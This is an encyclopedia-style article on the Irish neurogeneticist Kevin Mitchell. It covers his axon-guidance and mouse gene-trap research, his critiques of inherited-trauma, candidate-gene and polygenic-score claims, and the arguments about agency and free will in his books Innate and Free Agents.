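# Kevin Mitchell: neurogeneticist at Trinity College Dublin and author on agency

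## Training and laboratory research on how the brain is wired

Kevin J. Mitchell is an Irish neurogeneticist, a scientist who studies how genes shape the nervous system, and an associate professor at Trinity College Dublin. Outside the laboratory he is known for two books, *Innate* (2018), on inborn differences between people, and *Free Agents* (2023), on how evolution produced free will. *Free Agents* gives a biological account of what makes something an agent, and it is the main reason Mitchell features in discussions of artificial intelligence. According to the summary on Big Think's *Kevin J. Mitchell* page, he has since argued that artificial general intelligence (an AI system able to handle new problems across many fields as a capable person can) will not arise in systems that only take in data and cannot act on the world.

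Mitchell graduated in genetics from Trinity in 1991 and received his doctorate in 1997 from the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on fruit flies under the developmental neurobiologist Corey Goodman. He then switched to mice. Big Think's *Dr. Kevin J. Mitchell* lists two postdoctoral supervisors, Marc Tessier-Lavigne and Bill Skarnes, and two institutions, the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford. *Kevin J. Mitchell, Ph.D*, an entry in Neurotree, a database of who trained whom, dates the work with Tessier-Lavigne to 1998–2002. He joined the Trinity faculty in 2002 with a five-year grant of €1.75 million from Science Foundation Ireland for "the genetic basis of brain wiring in mice". EMBO, the European life-sciences organisation, made him a Young Investigator in 2004, and Trinity elected him a Fellow in 2009.

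In July 2018 he became Trinity's Senior Lecturer and Dean of Undergraduate Studies. The post involved coordinating undergraduate teaching and supervising admissions, according to The University Times. His staff profile, Trinity College Dublin's *Dr. Kevin Mitchell*, still describes him as dean, but David Shephard took over on 1 September 2021, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Trinity Board approves new senior leadership team* (2021).

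### How an axon finds its way

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals along an axon, a fibre that may run to the far side of the brain or down the length of the spinal cord. Each axon starts as a stub on a young cell and has to grow past many wrong partners to reach the right ones. Biologists call the steering of this growth axon guidance. The axon's tip is a mobile swelling called the growth cone. Its surface has receptors, proteins that bind particular molecules outside the cell. When receptors on one side of the cone bind an attractant, the cell's internal scaffolding extends on that side and the axon turns toward the source. A repellent has the opposite effect.

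Genes affect the brain's wiring indirectly. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the recipe for a protein, and some of these proteins are guidance signals or receptors for them. If a mutation, or change in the DNA, disables a guidance gene, a researcher can see which axons go astray and work out what the protein normally does.

Goodman's group did this at the midline of the fly embryo, a strip of cells that divides the left and right halves of the nerve cord. Some axons have to cross the strip once to connect the two halves, while others have to stay on their own side. Mitchell was first author of the group's paper on attraction, *Genetic analysis of Netrin genes in Drosophila*, published in *Neuron* in 1996. Flies have two Netrin genes, and cells at the midline make both proteins. In embryos that lacked both genes, the bundles of crossing axons were thin or missing, and some of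 the axons that run out to the muscles also had defects. Embryos in which every neuron made netrin also had faulty crossings, so it matters where the protein appears as well as whether it is present.

Attraction alone does not explain why axons leave the midline after reaching it. Kidd, Brose, Mitchell and colleagues found the missing part of the explanation in *Roundabout controls axon crossing of the CNS midline* (*Cell*, early 1998). In flies without a working *roundabout* gene, axons that belong on one side cross over, and axons that should cross once loop back and cross again, hence the name. The gene encodes a receptor called Robo. Later work showed that Robo binds Slit, a repellent that midline cells release.

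A growth cone with the netrin receptor Frazzled on its surface approaches the midline. It has very little Robo at this stage, so Slit hardly affects it, and it crosses. Afterwards, the amount of Robo on its surface rises and Slit drives it out of the midline. It then turns, runs lengthwise along the cord and does not cross again. An axon that belongs on one side has plenty of Robo from the beginning and never crosses.

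Much of this also holds in mammals. *Conserved roles for Slit and Robo proteins in midline commissural axon guidance* (2004) reports that when researchers removed both copies of all three Slit genes in mice, many spinal cord axons failed to leave the midline and others recrossed it.

The account of netrin's role has not held up as well. SDBonline's *Netrin-A and Netrin-B*, part of an online guide to fly genes, summarises a study in which fly axons still headed for the midline and reached it without any netrin, though some then failed to cross. Tethering netrin to the cells that make it, so that it could not spread, did not impair crossing. Netrin therefore seems to help axons cross at close range, while something else brings them to the midline. Mitchell contributed to this revision. In 2016 he and Guy Tear of King's College London, who had worked with him on Robo, described another gene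 that acts in parallel with netrin. According to SDBonline's summary, they argued that a simple balance of netrin attraction and Slit repulsion cannot account for every axon at the midline. So even a gene this closely involved in wiring specifies a receptor rather than a connection, and the axon's route depends on what its growth cone meets.

### Trapping genes in mice

In *Defining brain wiring patterns and mechanisms through gene trapping in mice*, Leighton, Mitchell, Goodrich and colleagues (2001) brought to mice something like the method fly geneticists use when they mutate genes at random and search thousands of embryos for misrouted axons. That method is harder to use in mice, which breed slowly and have much larger brains. Before 2001, researchers looking for the molecules that guide axons in vertebrates had mostly purified them from tissue, one at a time.

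A gene trap is a length of DNA that researchers insert at random into the genome of mouse stem cells. It has no promoter, the sequence that switches a gene on, so it is active only if it lands inside an active gene. The cell then joins the trap's RNA to the gene's and makes a truncated protein that usually does not work. The team used a version called the secretory trap, which favours genes for proteins that cells release or display on their surface, because guidance molecules are of this kind. They also added the gene for a marker enzyme, placental alkaline phosphatase, with a short sequence that makes the cell produce the enzyme as a separate protein whenever the trapped gene is on. The enzyme spreads down the axon, so a chemical stain can colour the whole fibre.

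Researchers then breed mice from the stem cells. A mouse has two copies of most genes. In a heterozygous animal, which has one trapped copy and one working copy, the axons generally grow normally and the stain shows their usual route. In a homozygous animal, both copies are broken, and the stain shows where the same axons go without the protein. Reporting on the paper in *The Scientist*, Weitzman noted that this comparison had revealed guidance functions for the gene *Semaphorin-6A* and for a member of the Eph gene family. Because the stain colours the cells that would have made the protein, a stained axon that strays suggests that the protein works in that axon's own cell and not only in the tissue it grows through.

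### From a misrouted axon to behaviour

Mitchell's Dublin laboratory studied *Semaphorin-6A* for more than a decade. The protein sits on the surface of cells and, with its partners the plexins, guides axons and helps migrating neurons settle in the right layer. Most of the early papers dealt with one brain region at a time. In *Mutation of Semaphorin-6A Disrupts Limbic and Cortical Connectivity and Models Neurodevelopmental Psychopathology* (2011), Rünker, O'Tuathaigh and colleagues traced the effects of mutating the gene across the whole animal, from anatomy through brain activity to behaviour. They used mice from the gene-trap screen, whose axons were already marked.

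The anatomical faults were widespread but small. In all nine homozygous newborns examined, one bundle of axons that normally links the two hemispheres failed to cross and ran down into the hypothalamus instead. In the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, neurons had drifted up into the top layer, which is normally almost free of cells. The fornix, a tract that carries axons out of the hippocampus (a region important for memory), was on average about a sixth smaller in cross-section in ten mutants than in eight heterozygous controls. This last defect varied a great deal from mouse to mouse, and even between the left and right sides of one brain. Because the two sides share the same genes and surroundings, a difference between them is a good example of what Mitchell later called developmental variation, differences caused by chance events in development rather than by genes or environment.

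Skull recordings from only four mutants and three controls showed roughly twice as much total electrical activity in the mutants, with a specific rise in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second). The behavioural tests used larger groups. Over six hours in an open arena, with 20 animals per genotype, the mutants moved more than normal mice. They had trouble recognising a familiar object after an hour and seemed less anxious. With an unfamiliar mouse, they sniffed more and climbed over it less. Only the male mutants did worse on a maze test of working memory. The antipsychotic clozapine returned both movement and alpha activity to normal.

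That drug response is the paper's strongest link to psychiatry, but it is still a loose one. Many treatments that scientists use to imitate psychosis in rodents make the animals hyperactive, and antipsychotics calm them, so the mutants fit a known pattern. But Rünker and colleagues found no change in resting levels of the chemical messenger dopamine or in the D2 receptors that antipsychotics block, either of which would have been the obvious explanation. They identified faults in the wiring and abnormal behaviours, but could not say which fault caused which behaviour. They concluded that the mice do not model schizophrenia or autism as a whole, and that no single mutant could, because each diagnosis probably covers many disorders with different causes.

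Evidence from people is still limited. In 2011, nobody had found a clear disease-causing mutation in the human gene, and the team conceded that the weak associations in their Irish sample might be false positives. *Neurodevelopmental Phenotypes and Brain Anomalies in Individuals With Heterozygous SEMA6A Variants* has since described 11 people with one probably damaged copy of the gene. All had a disorder of brain development: developmental delay, intellectual disability, autism or some combination. But five of the eight variants whose origin was known were inherited from a parent, and the study leaves open whether the gene causes a disorder or only raises the risk of one. Mice are an imperfect guide here too, since those with one damaged copy walked and explored normally.

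Mitchell has since become more critical of mouse models. McKenna (2020), in *Kevin Mitchell*, an interview for psychiatrists, quotes him calling genetic variants "extremely distal causes" of psychiatric conditions. In his view, the proximate cause is how the neural circuits are organised, while the conditions themselves "are defined at the level of human behaviour". In 2025 he told The Transmitter, in *Going against the gut*, that "autistic-like" behaviour in a mouse has no proven validity. His own group's earlier paper had "models neurodevelopmental psychopathology" in its title and listed altered social interaction among the findings that mattered for psychiatry. His later criticism doesn't affect that paper's anatomical findings, but it raises doubt about whether the mice's sniffing is relevant to autism.

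### Synaesthesia in families

The other line of work in Dublin started from synaesthesia, a human trait in which one kind of stimulus sets off an extra, involuntary experience of another kind. For example, a person may see a colour on hearing a word or reading a letter. Synaesthesia runs in families, and people, unlike mice, can describe what they experience.

For *Familial patterns and the origins of individual differences in synaesthesia* (2008), Barnett, Finucane and colleagues recruited 53 synaesthetes, 42 per cent of whom reported a parent, sibling or child with the condition. The team contacted as many of these relatives as it could and obtained complete data on 17 families. Earlier researchers had tended to study one type of synaesthesia at a time, but Barnett and colleagues asked about all types and found different ones within the same family. Even relatives with the same type could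 experience it differently.

The team reasonably inferred that relatives inherit a general disposition to synaesthesia, and that other factors determine which senses it joins and which colour goes with which letter. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a gene for seeing the letter A as red. The family survey could not show how many genes contribute. *A whole-genome scan and fine-mapping linkage study* (2008), which searched the DNA of families with the hearing-to-colour type, points to several genes and more than one pattern of inheritance. It also includes two cases of fathers passing the trait to sons, which a gene on the X chromosome cannot explain because a son gets his X from his mother.

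How the inherited part affects the brain is less certain. In *Synaesthesia and cortical connectivity*, Bargary and Mitchell (2008) argued that synaesthetes have physically different connections between areas of the cortex, against the rival view that everyone has these connections and synaesthetes only use them differently. Their argument fits the laboratory's years of research on mutations that redirect axons, but no one had shown that a human gene causes people to experience letters as coloured by changing connections in the brain.

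### Research in 2025 and 2026

Mitchell's most publicized recent paper, *Conceptual and methodological flaws undermine claims of a link* (Mitchell, Dahly and Bishop, 2026), reviewed more than 30 studies by other researchers on whether gut microbes contribute to autism and found no good evidence that they do. *Neuron* published it online in November 2025. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Link between gut microbiome and autism not backed by science, researchers say* (2025), the most cited comparisons had between 7 and 43 people per group, but reliable results would need thousands. The two larger studies that used siblings from the same household as controls found no difference in microbes. Mitchell saw the same problems that had undermined early psychiatric genetics, namely few subjects, many variables and no replication.

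Researchers in the field objected, telling DeMarco in *Criticism of Autism-Gut Microbiome Research Sparks Pushback* that they claim an association that might be useful for treatment and do not say microbes cause autism. This is only a partial answer, because a treatment aimed at microbes can only work if microbes affect the trait being treated. Their better reply is a randomised, placebo-controlled trial from 2024 in which children with autism who took a bacterial supplement improved on measures of social behaviour. The trial is worth repeating with more children, though that would not make the small comparisons reliable.

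The other recent project is about how fast animals see. The usual measure is the highest rate at which an animal can still tell a flickering light from a steady one. This is around 60 flashes per second in humans and over 200 in some insects and birds. In *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, Clinton Haarlem, Mitchell and colleagues compared this rate across 237 species. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) reports that flying animals scored about twice as high as non-flying ones. Predators that chase moving prey also scored higher than animals whose food stays still or moves slowly. The group has looked for a similar pattern among people, using sport as a stand-in for a fast way of life. In a doctoral thesis, Haarlem found that athletes had faster vision than non-athletes, but those in visually fast sports did no better than other athletes. This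 suggests that physical fitness may matter more than practice at watching things move.

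## The Wiring the Brain blog and the book Innate

Mitchell has used the name Wiring the Brain for a series of scientific meetings, a blog and a Twitter account, @WiringTheBrain. He told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A Word From* that the meetings were for people who study the same problems in different fields, from cell biology to psychiatry, and mostly do not talk to one another. The first two were in Ireland, in 2009 and 2011, and the series then moved to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State, for 2013, 2015 and 2017. The organisers expected about 250 people in 2013, according to Grantome's *2013 Wiring the Brain Conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory*.

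In 2013 the FPR, a research foundation, sent readers to the blog's web address for details of the Irish meetings. Mitchell writes for general readers as well as scientists. McKenna describes detailed attacks on overhyped neuroscience alongside philosophical essays on brain and mind. One post is about how much innate knowledge a genome can encode, and another, from 2026, is about AI consciousness. Some of the claims he attacks were presented at his own meetings. In 2011, for example, The Transmitter reported from Ireland on research in which early trauma altered behaviour and gene expression across three generations of mice.

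### Inherited trauma

Epigenetics is the study of how cells attach chemical marks to DNA that help to turn genes on or off without changing the sequence. Many popular articles claim that famine or violence leaves such marks on people, who then pass them to their children and grandchildren. In *Grandma's trauma*, a post of May 2018, Mitchell examined the evidence for this claim. He accepted that something like this happens in plants and nematode worms, and in special circumstances in mice. For humans, he went through the most cited papers one by one.

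Pembrey and colleagues (2006) used records on 303 people from Överkalix, in northern Sweden, to compare their age at death with their grandparents' food supply. Mitchell noted that they found no general effect. They reported that a paternal grandfather's food supply mattered only to grandsons, and a paternal grandmother's only to granddaughters. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and the team proposed an explanation involving the sex chromosomes afterwards.

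This troubled Mitchell because so many comparisons were possible. Four grandparents, two sexes of grandchild and three periods of the grandparent's early life make 24. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With 24 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is still about 71 per cent. A later paper on 317 people from Överkalix found raised cardiovascular mortality only in women whose paternal grandmothers had lived through a sharp change in food supply. Their estimated risk was 2.69 times normal, but the margin of error ran from 1.05 to 6.92, so the data were compatible with almost no effect.

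Studies of the Dutch famine of 1944–45 gave Mitchell an even better example. In 2008, researchers reported that women exposed to the famine in the womb had babies who were slightly shorter and fatter for their length, while exposed men's children showed no effect. In 2013, the same group surveyed 360 of these children as adults and found that the exposed men's children were heavier, by 4.9 kilograms on average, but the exposed women's were not. Birth length and adult weight are different measures, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But neither paper predicted which parent would matter, and noise would produce a switch like this.

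Besides the statistics, Mitchell blamed the way such papers are reviewed, cited and reported. Journals send them to reviewers who already believe in the effect, other scientists cite the headline without checking the data, and the press likes the story. Readers like it too, because it seems to free them from genetic destiny. In *Epigenetics on the mind*, he added the biological objection that the activity of any one gene usually has only a complex and indirect relation to a psychological trait. He told McKenna that experience changes people through their neuroanatomy rather than through patterns of gene expression.

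His verdict on the human evidence has held up fairly well. *How epigenetic inheritance fails to explain the Black White health gap* (2025), a review of the claim that the trauma of slavery still affects health through inherited marks, also found little evidence for it. A study of Syrian refugee families did find differences at 35 places in the genome linked to a person's own exposure to war or their grandmother's during pregnancy, but The Mental Elf points out that nobody has tied these differences to health. However, small samples are too weak to establish an inherited effect or to rule out a modest one.

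### Candidate genes and brain scans

Mitchell makes much the same complaint about early psychiatric genetics. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose one or two genes they already suspect and test whether people with different versions differ in some trait or diagnosis. Common variants mostly have tiny effects, which a small study will usually miss. The differences that do reach significance are therefore often flukes or exaggerations, and journals prefer to publish positive results. Brain imaging makes this worse because a researcher can test each gene against many brain measurements. Flint and Munafò (2013), in *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics*, found many false positives in such studies.

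Larger samples have supported this. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who blogs as deevybee (2017), described an analysis of 6,165 scans of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. It found no significant association with any of the candidate variants reported in earlier studies, and the researchers thought a lack of statistical power was unlikely to explain this. Bishop noted that Mitchell had made very similar points about brain-scan biomarkers in a 2015 post.

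Mitchell doubts some uses of brain scans even when the sample is large. In July 2019 a team published a study of more than 800 prisoners that linked homicide to reduced grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies. Mitchell responded within days with *The murderous brain*, in which he asked whether scans can distinguish murderers. Two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap, so a group difference may be useless for picking out an individual. According to the University of Chicago, the team said it could not show that the reduced grey matter caused the violence. Mitchell also told McKenna that the same mental state may look different in two people's brains, so he does not expect scans to diagnose psychiatric conditions. The question matters in practice because a US court first heard brain-scan evidence on psychopathy in a 2009 homicide case,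 as Larsen recounts in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*.

### Income and DNA

*Genome-wide analysis identifies molecular systems and 149 genetic loci associated with income* (Hill, Davies and colleagues, 2019) is a genome-wide association study of 286,301 people from UK Biobank, a large health database. Instead of testing one gene chosen on a hunch, researchers using this method search millions of places in the genome for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. The team found 30 regions associated with income. Together, the common variants they measured accounted for about 7.4 per cent of the variation in household income. Even with this large sample, a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants, predicted only 2.5 per cent of the variation in a separate Scottish sample.

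In his post "Is your future income written in your DNA?", Mitchell argued that the environment mattered more than the team had allowed for, according to Nebula Genomics' *Can income be linked to genetics?*. Parents pass on money, neighbourhoods and schools along with DNA. If a variant is common in families that have been rich for generations, it will be associated with income even if it has no effect on income. A larger sample would measure this misleading association more precisely without removing the bias. Later work supports the objection. Arbel Harpak, a geneticist who helped to devise a test for such confounding, told Vice in *A study tried to use genetics to explain why people are poor* that household income stood out as clearly affected.

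### The argument of *Innate*

*Innate* (2018) argues that people differ from birth in ways that are hard to change, and that genes are a large part of the reason, although readers of the blog could easily have thought Mitchell opposed genetic explanations. The book also argues that genes are not the only inborn source of difference.

The argument starts with the genome, which specifies a developmental programme rather than a plan of the finished brain. In this programme, cells make particular proteins at particular times, and those proteins cause neurons to multiply, migrate and connect. The receptors that steer axons, which Mitchell had studied in flies and mice, are a small part of the programme.

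The programme does not run exactly the same way twice. Bishop (2019) explains one reason in *How Chance, Environment, and Genes Determine Neurodevelopment*, a long review of the book. Cells copy their genes into messenger RNA, the working copy from which they make proteins, in irregular bursts. Two cells with the same DNA can therefore have different amounts of a protein at a given moment. Some proteins control other genes, so a small early difference can cascade into a large one. Identical twins start with the same genome but develop different brains, even before their experiences differ.

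Mitchell counts this developmental variation as a third source of difference, alongside genes and environment. A person can therefore have an inborn trait that neither parent passed on. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he writes that "stochastic developmental variation will play a large role" in how genetic differences affect each person. Audiences wanted to know what this meant for free will, which became the subject of his next book.

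*Innate* also uses chance to explain why one mutation can affect people so differently. Mitchell suggests that many mutations make development less stable in general, so ordinary random disturbances have larger effects. Bishop gives the example of children who lack a stretch of chromosome 16. Some have autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or intellectual disability, while 52 per cent have no psychiatric diagnosis. She points out that other genes or the environment could also produce this range. Identical twins and inbred animals are better evidence for chance because their genes match.

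### What 50 per cent heritability means

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that is due to genetic differences. Mitchell told McKenna that 50 per cent heritability for intelligence does not mean that half of a person's intelligence comes from genes. Suppose the scores on a test have a variance (the average squared distance from the average score) of 200, the sum of 100 from genetic differences, 80 from chance in development and 20 from differences in environment. Heritability is then 100 divided by 200, or 50 per cent.

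Two people both score 112, which is 12 points above the average. For the first, genes add 2 points, development adds 9 and environment adds 1. For the second, genes add 14, development subtracts 3 and environment adds 1. The 50 per cent describes how scores vary across everyone who takes the test. Genes don't account for half of either person's 12-point difference from the average, or for half of either person's whole score.

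Most of the other 50 per cent is not environmental either. If everyone had exactly the same environment, the variance would fall only from 200 to 180. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, identical twins would then still differ by about 10 points on average, compared with 15 for unrelated people. Heritability would rise to 56 per cent without any change in people's genes.

Twin researchers attribute differences between identical twins raised together to the "non-shared environment", a label that suggests the twins had different experiences. Bishop agrees with Mitchell that chance in early development can also produce these differences. The category covers whatever remains after researchers have accounted for genes and a shared home, including measurement error and experiences that only one twin had. Mitchell is right that it need not be environmental, but twin data alone cannot show how much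 of it is developmental chance.

### The disagreement with Robert Plomin

The behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin published *Blueprint*, a book on DNA and personality, in the same year as *Innate*. He and Mitchell both think that psychological traits are partly heritable, but they disagree about how much a polygenic score can predict about one person. In his *Scientific American* article *Is Our Future Really Written in Our Genes?*, Mitchell disputed a new book's claim that DNA can predict a person's future from birth with "100 percent reliability". A DNA test is reliable in that it gives the same result at birth and at fifty, but this consistency does not show that the result can predict anything.

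Mitchell's main objection is that people with the same score vary widely. Suppose a polygenic score captures 10 per cent of the variance on the invented test, far more than the income score did. Someone whose polygenic score is higher than about 98 per cent of the population's would have an expected result of 109, but 95 per cent of such people would have results between about 83 and 135. Even a score that captured every genetic difference would leave a margin of about 20 points either way. Larger studies can improve the score but cannot remove that margin. If much of the margin comes from developmental chance, measuring people's environments will not remove it either.

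Mitchell also told McKenna that these scores cover only about half of genetic effects, because they leave out rare, recent mutations with larger effects. In 2012, he argued that rare mutations that differ from family to family might be responsible for conditions like schizophrenia, which most geneticists then explained by many common variants. He has since softened this view. By Bishop's account, he says in *Innate* that common variants set a background level of risk and that a rare mutation may then determine whether a disorder appears.

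Polygenic scores can still be useful. Bishop cites Daniel Benjamin, who worked on a score for educational attainment and thought it too weak to predict individuals' schooling but useful for allowing for genetic differences when researchers test an educational programme. Even that use has a problem, because the score predicted less well when the team compared siblings, which suggests that part of its power came from differences between families.

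Mitchell also criticizes some commentators in the British press for treating the partly genetic basis of intelligence as evidence that successful people have earned their place. He regards IQ scores as a measure of achievement rather than potential and points out that many successful people had money and connections as well as talent.

### Objections and later evidence

Bishop, who some years later wrote the critique of research on autism and gut microbes with Mitchell, called *Innate* "essential reading", but her review also found a difficulty in its argument. Mitchell argues that brain development varies more in males, and cites evidence that they are over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the range of ability. He also argues that unstable development usually does harm, and sums up his position, "rather bluntly" in Bishop's view, by saying that there are genes for stupidity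 but none for intelligence. Harmful instability could explain the extra males at the bottom, but not those at the top unless chance can sometimes improve a brain.

Mitchell suggests in the book that instability might occasionally produce very high ability, but Bishop thought that this conflicted with the rest of his account. She proposed testing whether exceptional male mathematicians or chess players are good at everything or have weaknesses elsewhere. If they have weaknesses, instability could explain a narrow talent that comes with weaker abilities in other areas. She also admitted that she did not know how solid the evidence was for extra males at the top.

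Evidence for developmental variation is strongest in animals, such as the *Semaphorin-6A* mice whose defects differed between the two sides of one brain. In a December 2025 seminar listed on World Wide, Bassem Hassan of the Paris Brain Institute described how individual differences in wiring arise in the visual system of developing fruit flies and help make one fly behave differently from another. This supports the mechanism that *Innate* proposes but does not show how large the effect is in people. Hassan still called the role of developmental noise in behaviour "understudied", seven years after the book came out.

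## Free Agents and the theory of agency

When Mitchell gave talks about *Innate*, people in the audience often asked whether anyone really makes decisions if genes and brain development, which nobody chooses, both affect behaviour. Mitchell told the podcast Brain Inspired in 2023 that this was "a very valid concern" and that it made him think much harder about free will.

Another reason came from neuroscience, where researchers use a technique called optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on or off with light in a living animal. They can make the animal turn left, fall asleep or start hunting, and can implant a memory. Many neuroscientists conclude from such experiments that decisions are nothing more than circuits firing, and that beliefs and desires don't cause them. Mitchell thinks they have this backwards, because a person uses neural circuits to decide, just as an animal uses legs to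 walk.

In 2018, the year *Innate* came out, Mitchell published an article called "Does Neuroscience Leave Room for Free Will?". He answered that question fully in *Free Agents* (2023), where he defends free will without appealing to a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. He writes in the book that "the 'ghost' is the machine at work" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Mitchell's Free Agents*).

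### From a bacterium to a person

Mitchell starts with agency, the capacity of an organism to act for its own reasons and so be a cause of what happens, and leaves human free will for later. Rocks and planets don't have agency, because things happen to them without their doing anything.

A living cell has to work to stay in existence, unlike a rock, which lasts because it is hard. The cell takes in food and uses the energy to keep rebuilding itself, and its membrane keeps the inside different from the outside. Its atoms come and go, but the pattern of activity continues. Because the cell lasts only as long as it keeps this activity going, things can go well or badly for it, which philosophers call normativity.

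The gut bacterium *E. coli* shows how signals can have meaning for such a system. Receptors in its membrane bind food molecules and change shape, which sets off a chain of reactions that ends at the flagella, the rotating filaments that propel the bacterium. It swims more or less straight for about a second, then tumbles and heads in a random new direction. Its chemistry in effect compares the amount of food now with the amount a few seconds ago. When food is increasing, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it, and it gradually moves towards the food.

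Mitchell and his doctoral student Henry Potter argue in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) that the food molecule means something good to the bacterium. It has this meaning because bacteria that moved towards such molecules survived and left descendants, so natural selection built the response into the cells alive today. The molecule is good for the whole cell rather than for the receptor, because it is the whole cell that survives or dies.

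Potter and Mitchell also deny that the chain from receptor to flagella causes the behaviour by itself. The cell's energy supply and the temperature and acidity around it all alter how the chain works, so the same food signal can have different effects. Experimenters see a simple line of cause and effect because they hold everything else constant. This is a good reason not to single out one pathway, although a sceptic could still regard the cell as a machine with many interacting parts.

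Nervous systems let animals do more than respond. An animal can learn about its surroundings, build a model of them and try out possible actions in that model before taking one. Humans can also think about their own reasons for acting.

Like the bacterium, a woman who gets a job offer from another country has something at stake, and her response depends on her whole condition. But natural selection has not given her a response to this particular offer, so she has to imagine living abroad, compare it with staying, and remember how an earlier move turned out. Unlike the bacterium, which cannot question whether it should want food, she may notice that she mainly wants the job to impress her father and decide that this is a bad reason to take it.

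Potter and Mitchell reserve the term "free will" for this extra ability to reason about one's own reasons. Agency is necessary for free will but not sufficient. They give eight criteria for agency, including activity that starts inside the system and a history that gives its signals meaning, and treat each as a matter of degree. They allow that nonliving things could in principle be agents, but they don't attribute agency to every biological system. Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), rejects the claim that embryos purposefully control their own development.

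### Whether the smallest parts do all the work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim posed a problem for any theory of this kind. If the laws of physics and the particles that make up the woman already account for every movement she makes, there seems to be nothing left for her to cause.

Part of Potter and Mitchell's reply rests on multiple realisability, which means that many different small-scale arrangements can amount to the same large-scale pattern. For example, a neuron might fire whenever it receives at least ten pulses within a fiftieth of a second. It does not matter which neighbours send the pulses, or whether their timing varies slightly, but with nine pulses the neuron stays silent. Removing a cause should normally prevent its effect. Changing the exact arrangement of the ten pulses does not prevent the neuron from firing, but reducing their number does. Potter and Mitchell conclude that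 the cause is the larger pattern, here the number of pulses, and not the exact arrangement. They apply the same reasoning to groups of neurons whose patterns correspond to beliefs and goals.

The argument shows why "at least ten pulses" is a better explanation than a list of every molecule involved. It does not refute Kim, because the exact arrangement of molecules was still enough to make the neuron fire. The number of pulses would matter in the same way even if physics fixed every event in advance. To show that the smallest parts do not fully determine what happens, Potter and Mitchell need indeterminism, the view that the present physical state of the world does not fix a single future.

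### An open future

Quantum mechanics normally gives only probabilities for what a measurement will show. In the 2022 paper, Potter and Mitchell take this to mean that even a complete description of a system's particles does not settle what it will do next. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025), written with the physicist George Ellis, extended the argument to larger objects. As Potter presents the argument in the thesis, physical properties never have perfectly exact values. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, this inexactness means that later states are not fixed, and Potter counts the brain as such a system. On this view, randomness is always present rather than an occasional interruption of an otherwise fixed process, so the next moment can go only a few ways while the distant future is wide open.

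Philosophers have usually asked how anyone could be free in a universe with one possible future. Mitchell thinks that if many futures are possible, the difficulty is to explain how an organism controls which of them comes about. He answers that the organisation of a living thing limits what its parts do, and so makes some outcomes much more likely than others. The bacterium's tumbles point it in random directions, but its chemistry times them so that it reaches the food. People do something similar over longer periods by making plans. Mitchell used the interview as an example. He had agreed to talk for an hour or two, so he was not going to get up and leave.

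Physics does not settle whether the future is open in this sense. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as the many-worlds interpretation, are deterministic and predict the same experimental results. A critic can also say that a cell's organisation is itself an arrangement of particles, so a complete physical description would already include it and would give the probability of everything the cell might do.

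The two halves of the theory are also in tension. The argument from multiple realisability depends on neurons being insensitive to small differences, whereas an open future depends on small differences growing until they change what a person does. Both can happen in one brain, and Potter cites evidence that networks of neurons often operate near a balance between stability and flexibility. But this evidence doesn't show how often noise changes a decision the person cares about.

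Mitchell thinks organisms sometimes use randomness directly. An animal that always dodges left is easy to catch, and some professional poker players use a randomiser to decide whether to bet. When a person's usual approach is failing, the locus coeruleus, a small region in the brainstem, releases norepinephrine, which seems to make less obvious ideas more likely to come up. The person can then judge those ideas before acting.

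Mitchell uses the same idea to explain a famous experiment by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In 1983 Libet asked volunteers to flick their wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a moving clock hand when they felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow rise in brain activity, called the readiness potential, that started about 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people took this as evidence against free will, because the decision seemed to have been made in the brain before the person was aware of it.

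Mitchell points out that the volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. They had already made the decision that mattered, to take part, so they could let random fluctuations in the brain settle the timing. The analysis also makes the rise look more inevitable than it is. Researchers line up recordings at the moment of movement and look backwards, so they see only the rises that ended in movement. When they line up recordings at a random sound instead, the activity drifts up and down, and often no movement follows.

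Liad Mudrik and Uri Maoz later had people choose between charities that would receive real money. The readiness potential was missing before choices that the participants cared about. According to *Do We Have Free Will?* (Rome, 2025), even the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies free will, accepts that Libet's results apply mainly to artificial situations. Libet's experiment is therefore poor evidence against free will, though its failure to disprove free will is not evidence that people have it.

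### Whether chance gives control

If the woman accepts the job and the universe then rewinds to the moment before her choice, she might decline it the second time. Her character, memories and thoughts up to that point would be the same both times. Nothing about her would explain the different choice, so it looks like luck. Philosophers call this the luck objection, and it threatens any view on which free choices are undetermined.

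Potter and Mitchell (2026) answer in *Chance, choice, and control* that most versions of the objection assume the wrong model of a decision. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Potter quotes in the thesis, imagined a quantum event in his brain suddenly making him run into the garden and eat a slug. Potter replies that there is no evidence that mammals' decisions generally depend on one neuron firing once, let alone on a single quantum event. Noise is everywhere in the brain, and the person's control consists in managing it. Potter and Mitchell therefore think an action can be both undetermined and under the person's control.

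This deals with the slug, but it is less convincing about the job. Even if the noise is spread across the whole brain, no difference in the woman explains why she accepts once and declines once. Potter and Mitchell could say that she is in control either way, because she has good reasons of her own for each choice and would act on them. That seems right, but then her control comes from her reasons and reasoning, and the noise contributes nothing to it.

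*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on the paper, accepts that evolved organisms have real causal powers but argues that an open future does not make their actions any more up to them. Potter and Mitchell themselves say that an organism has to constrain the randomness in its parts to have any control. It is also unclear why anyone would want the power to choose against everything that their character and deliberation support.

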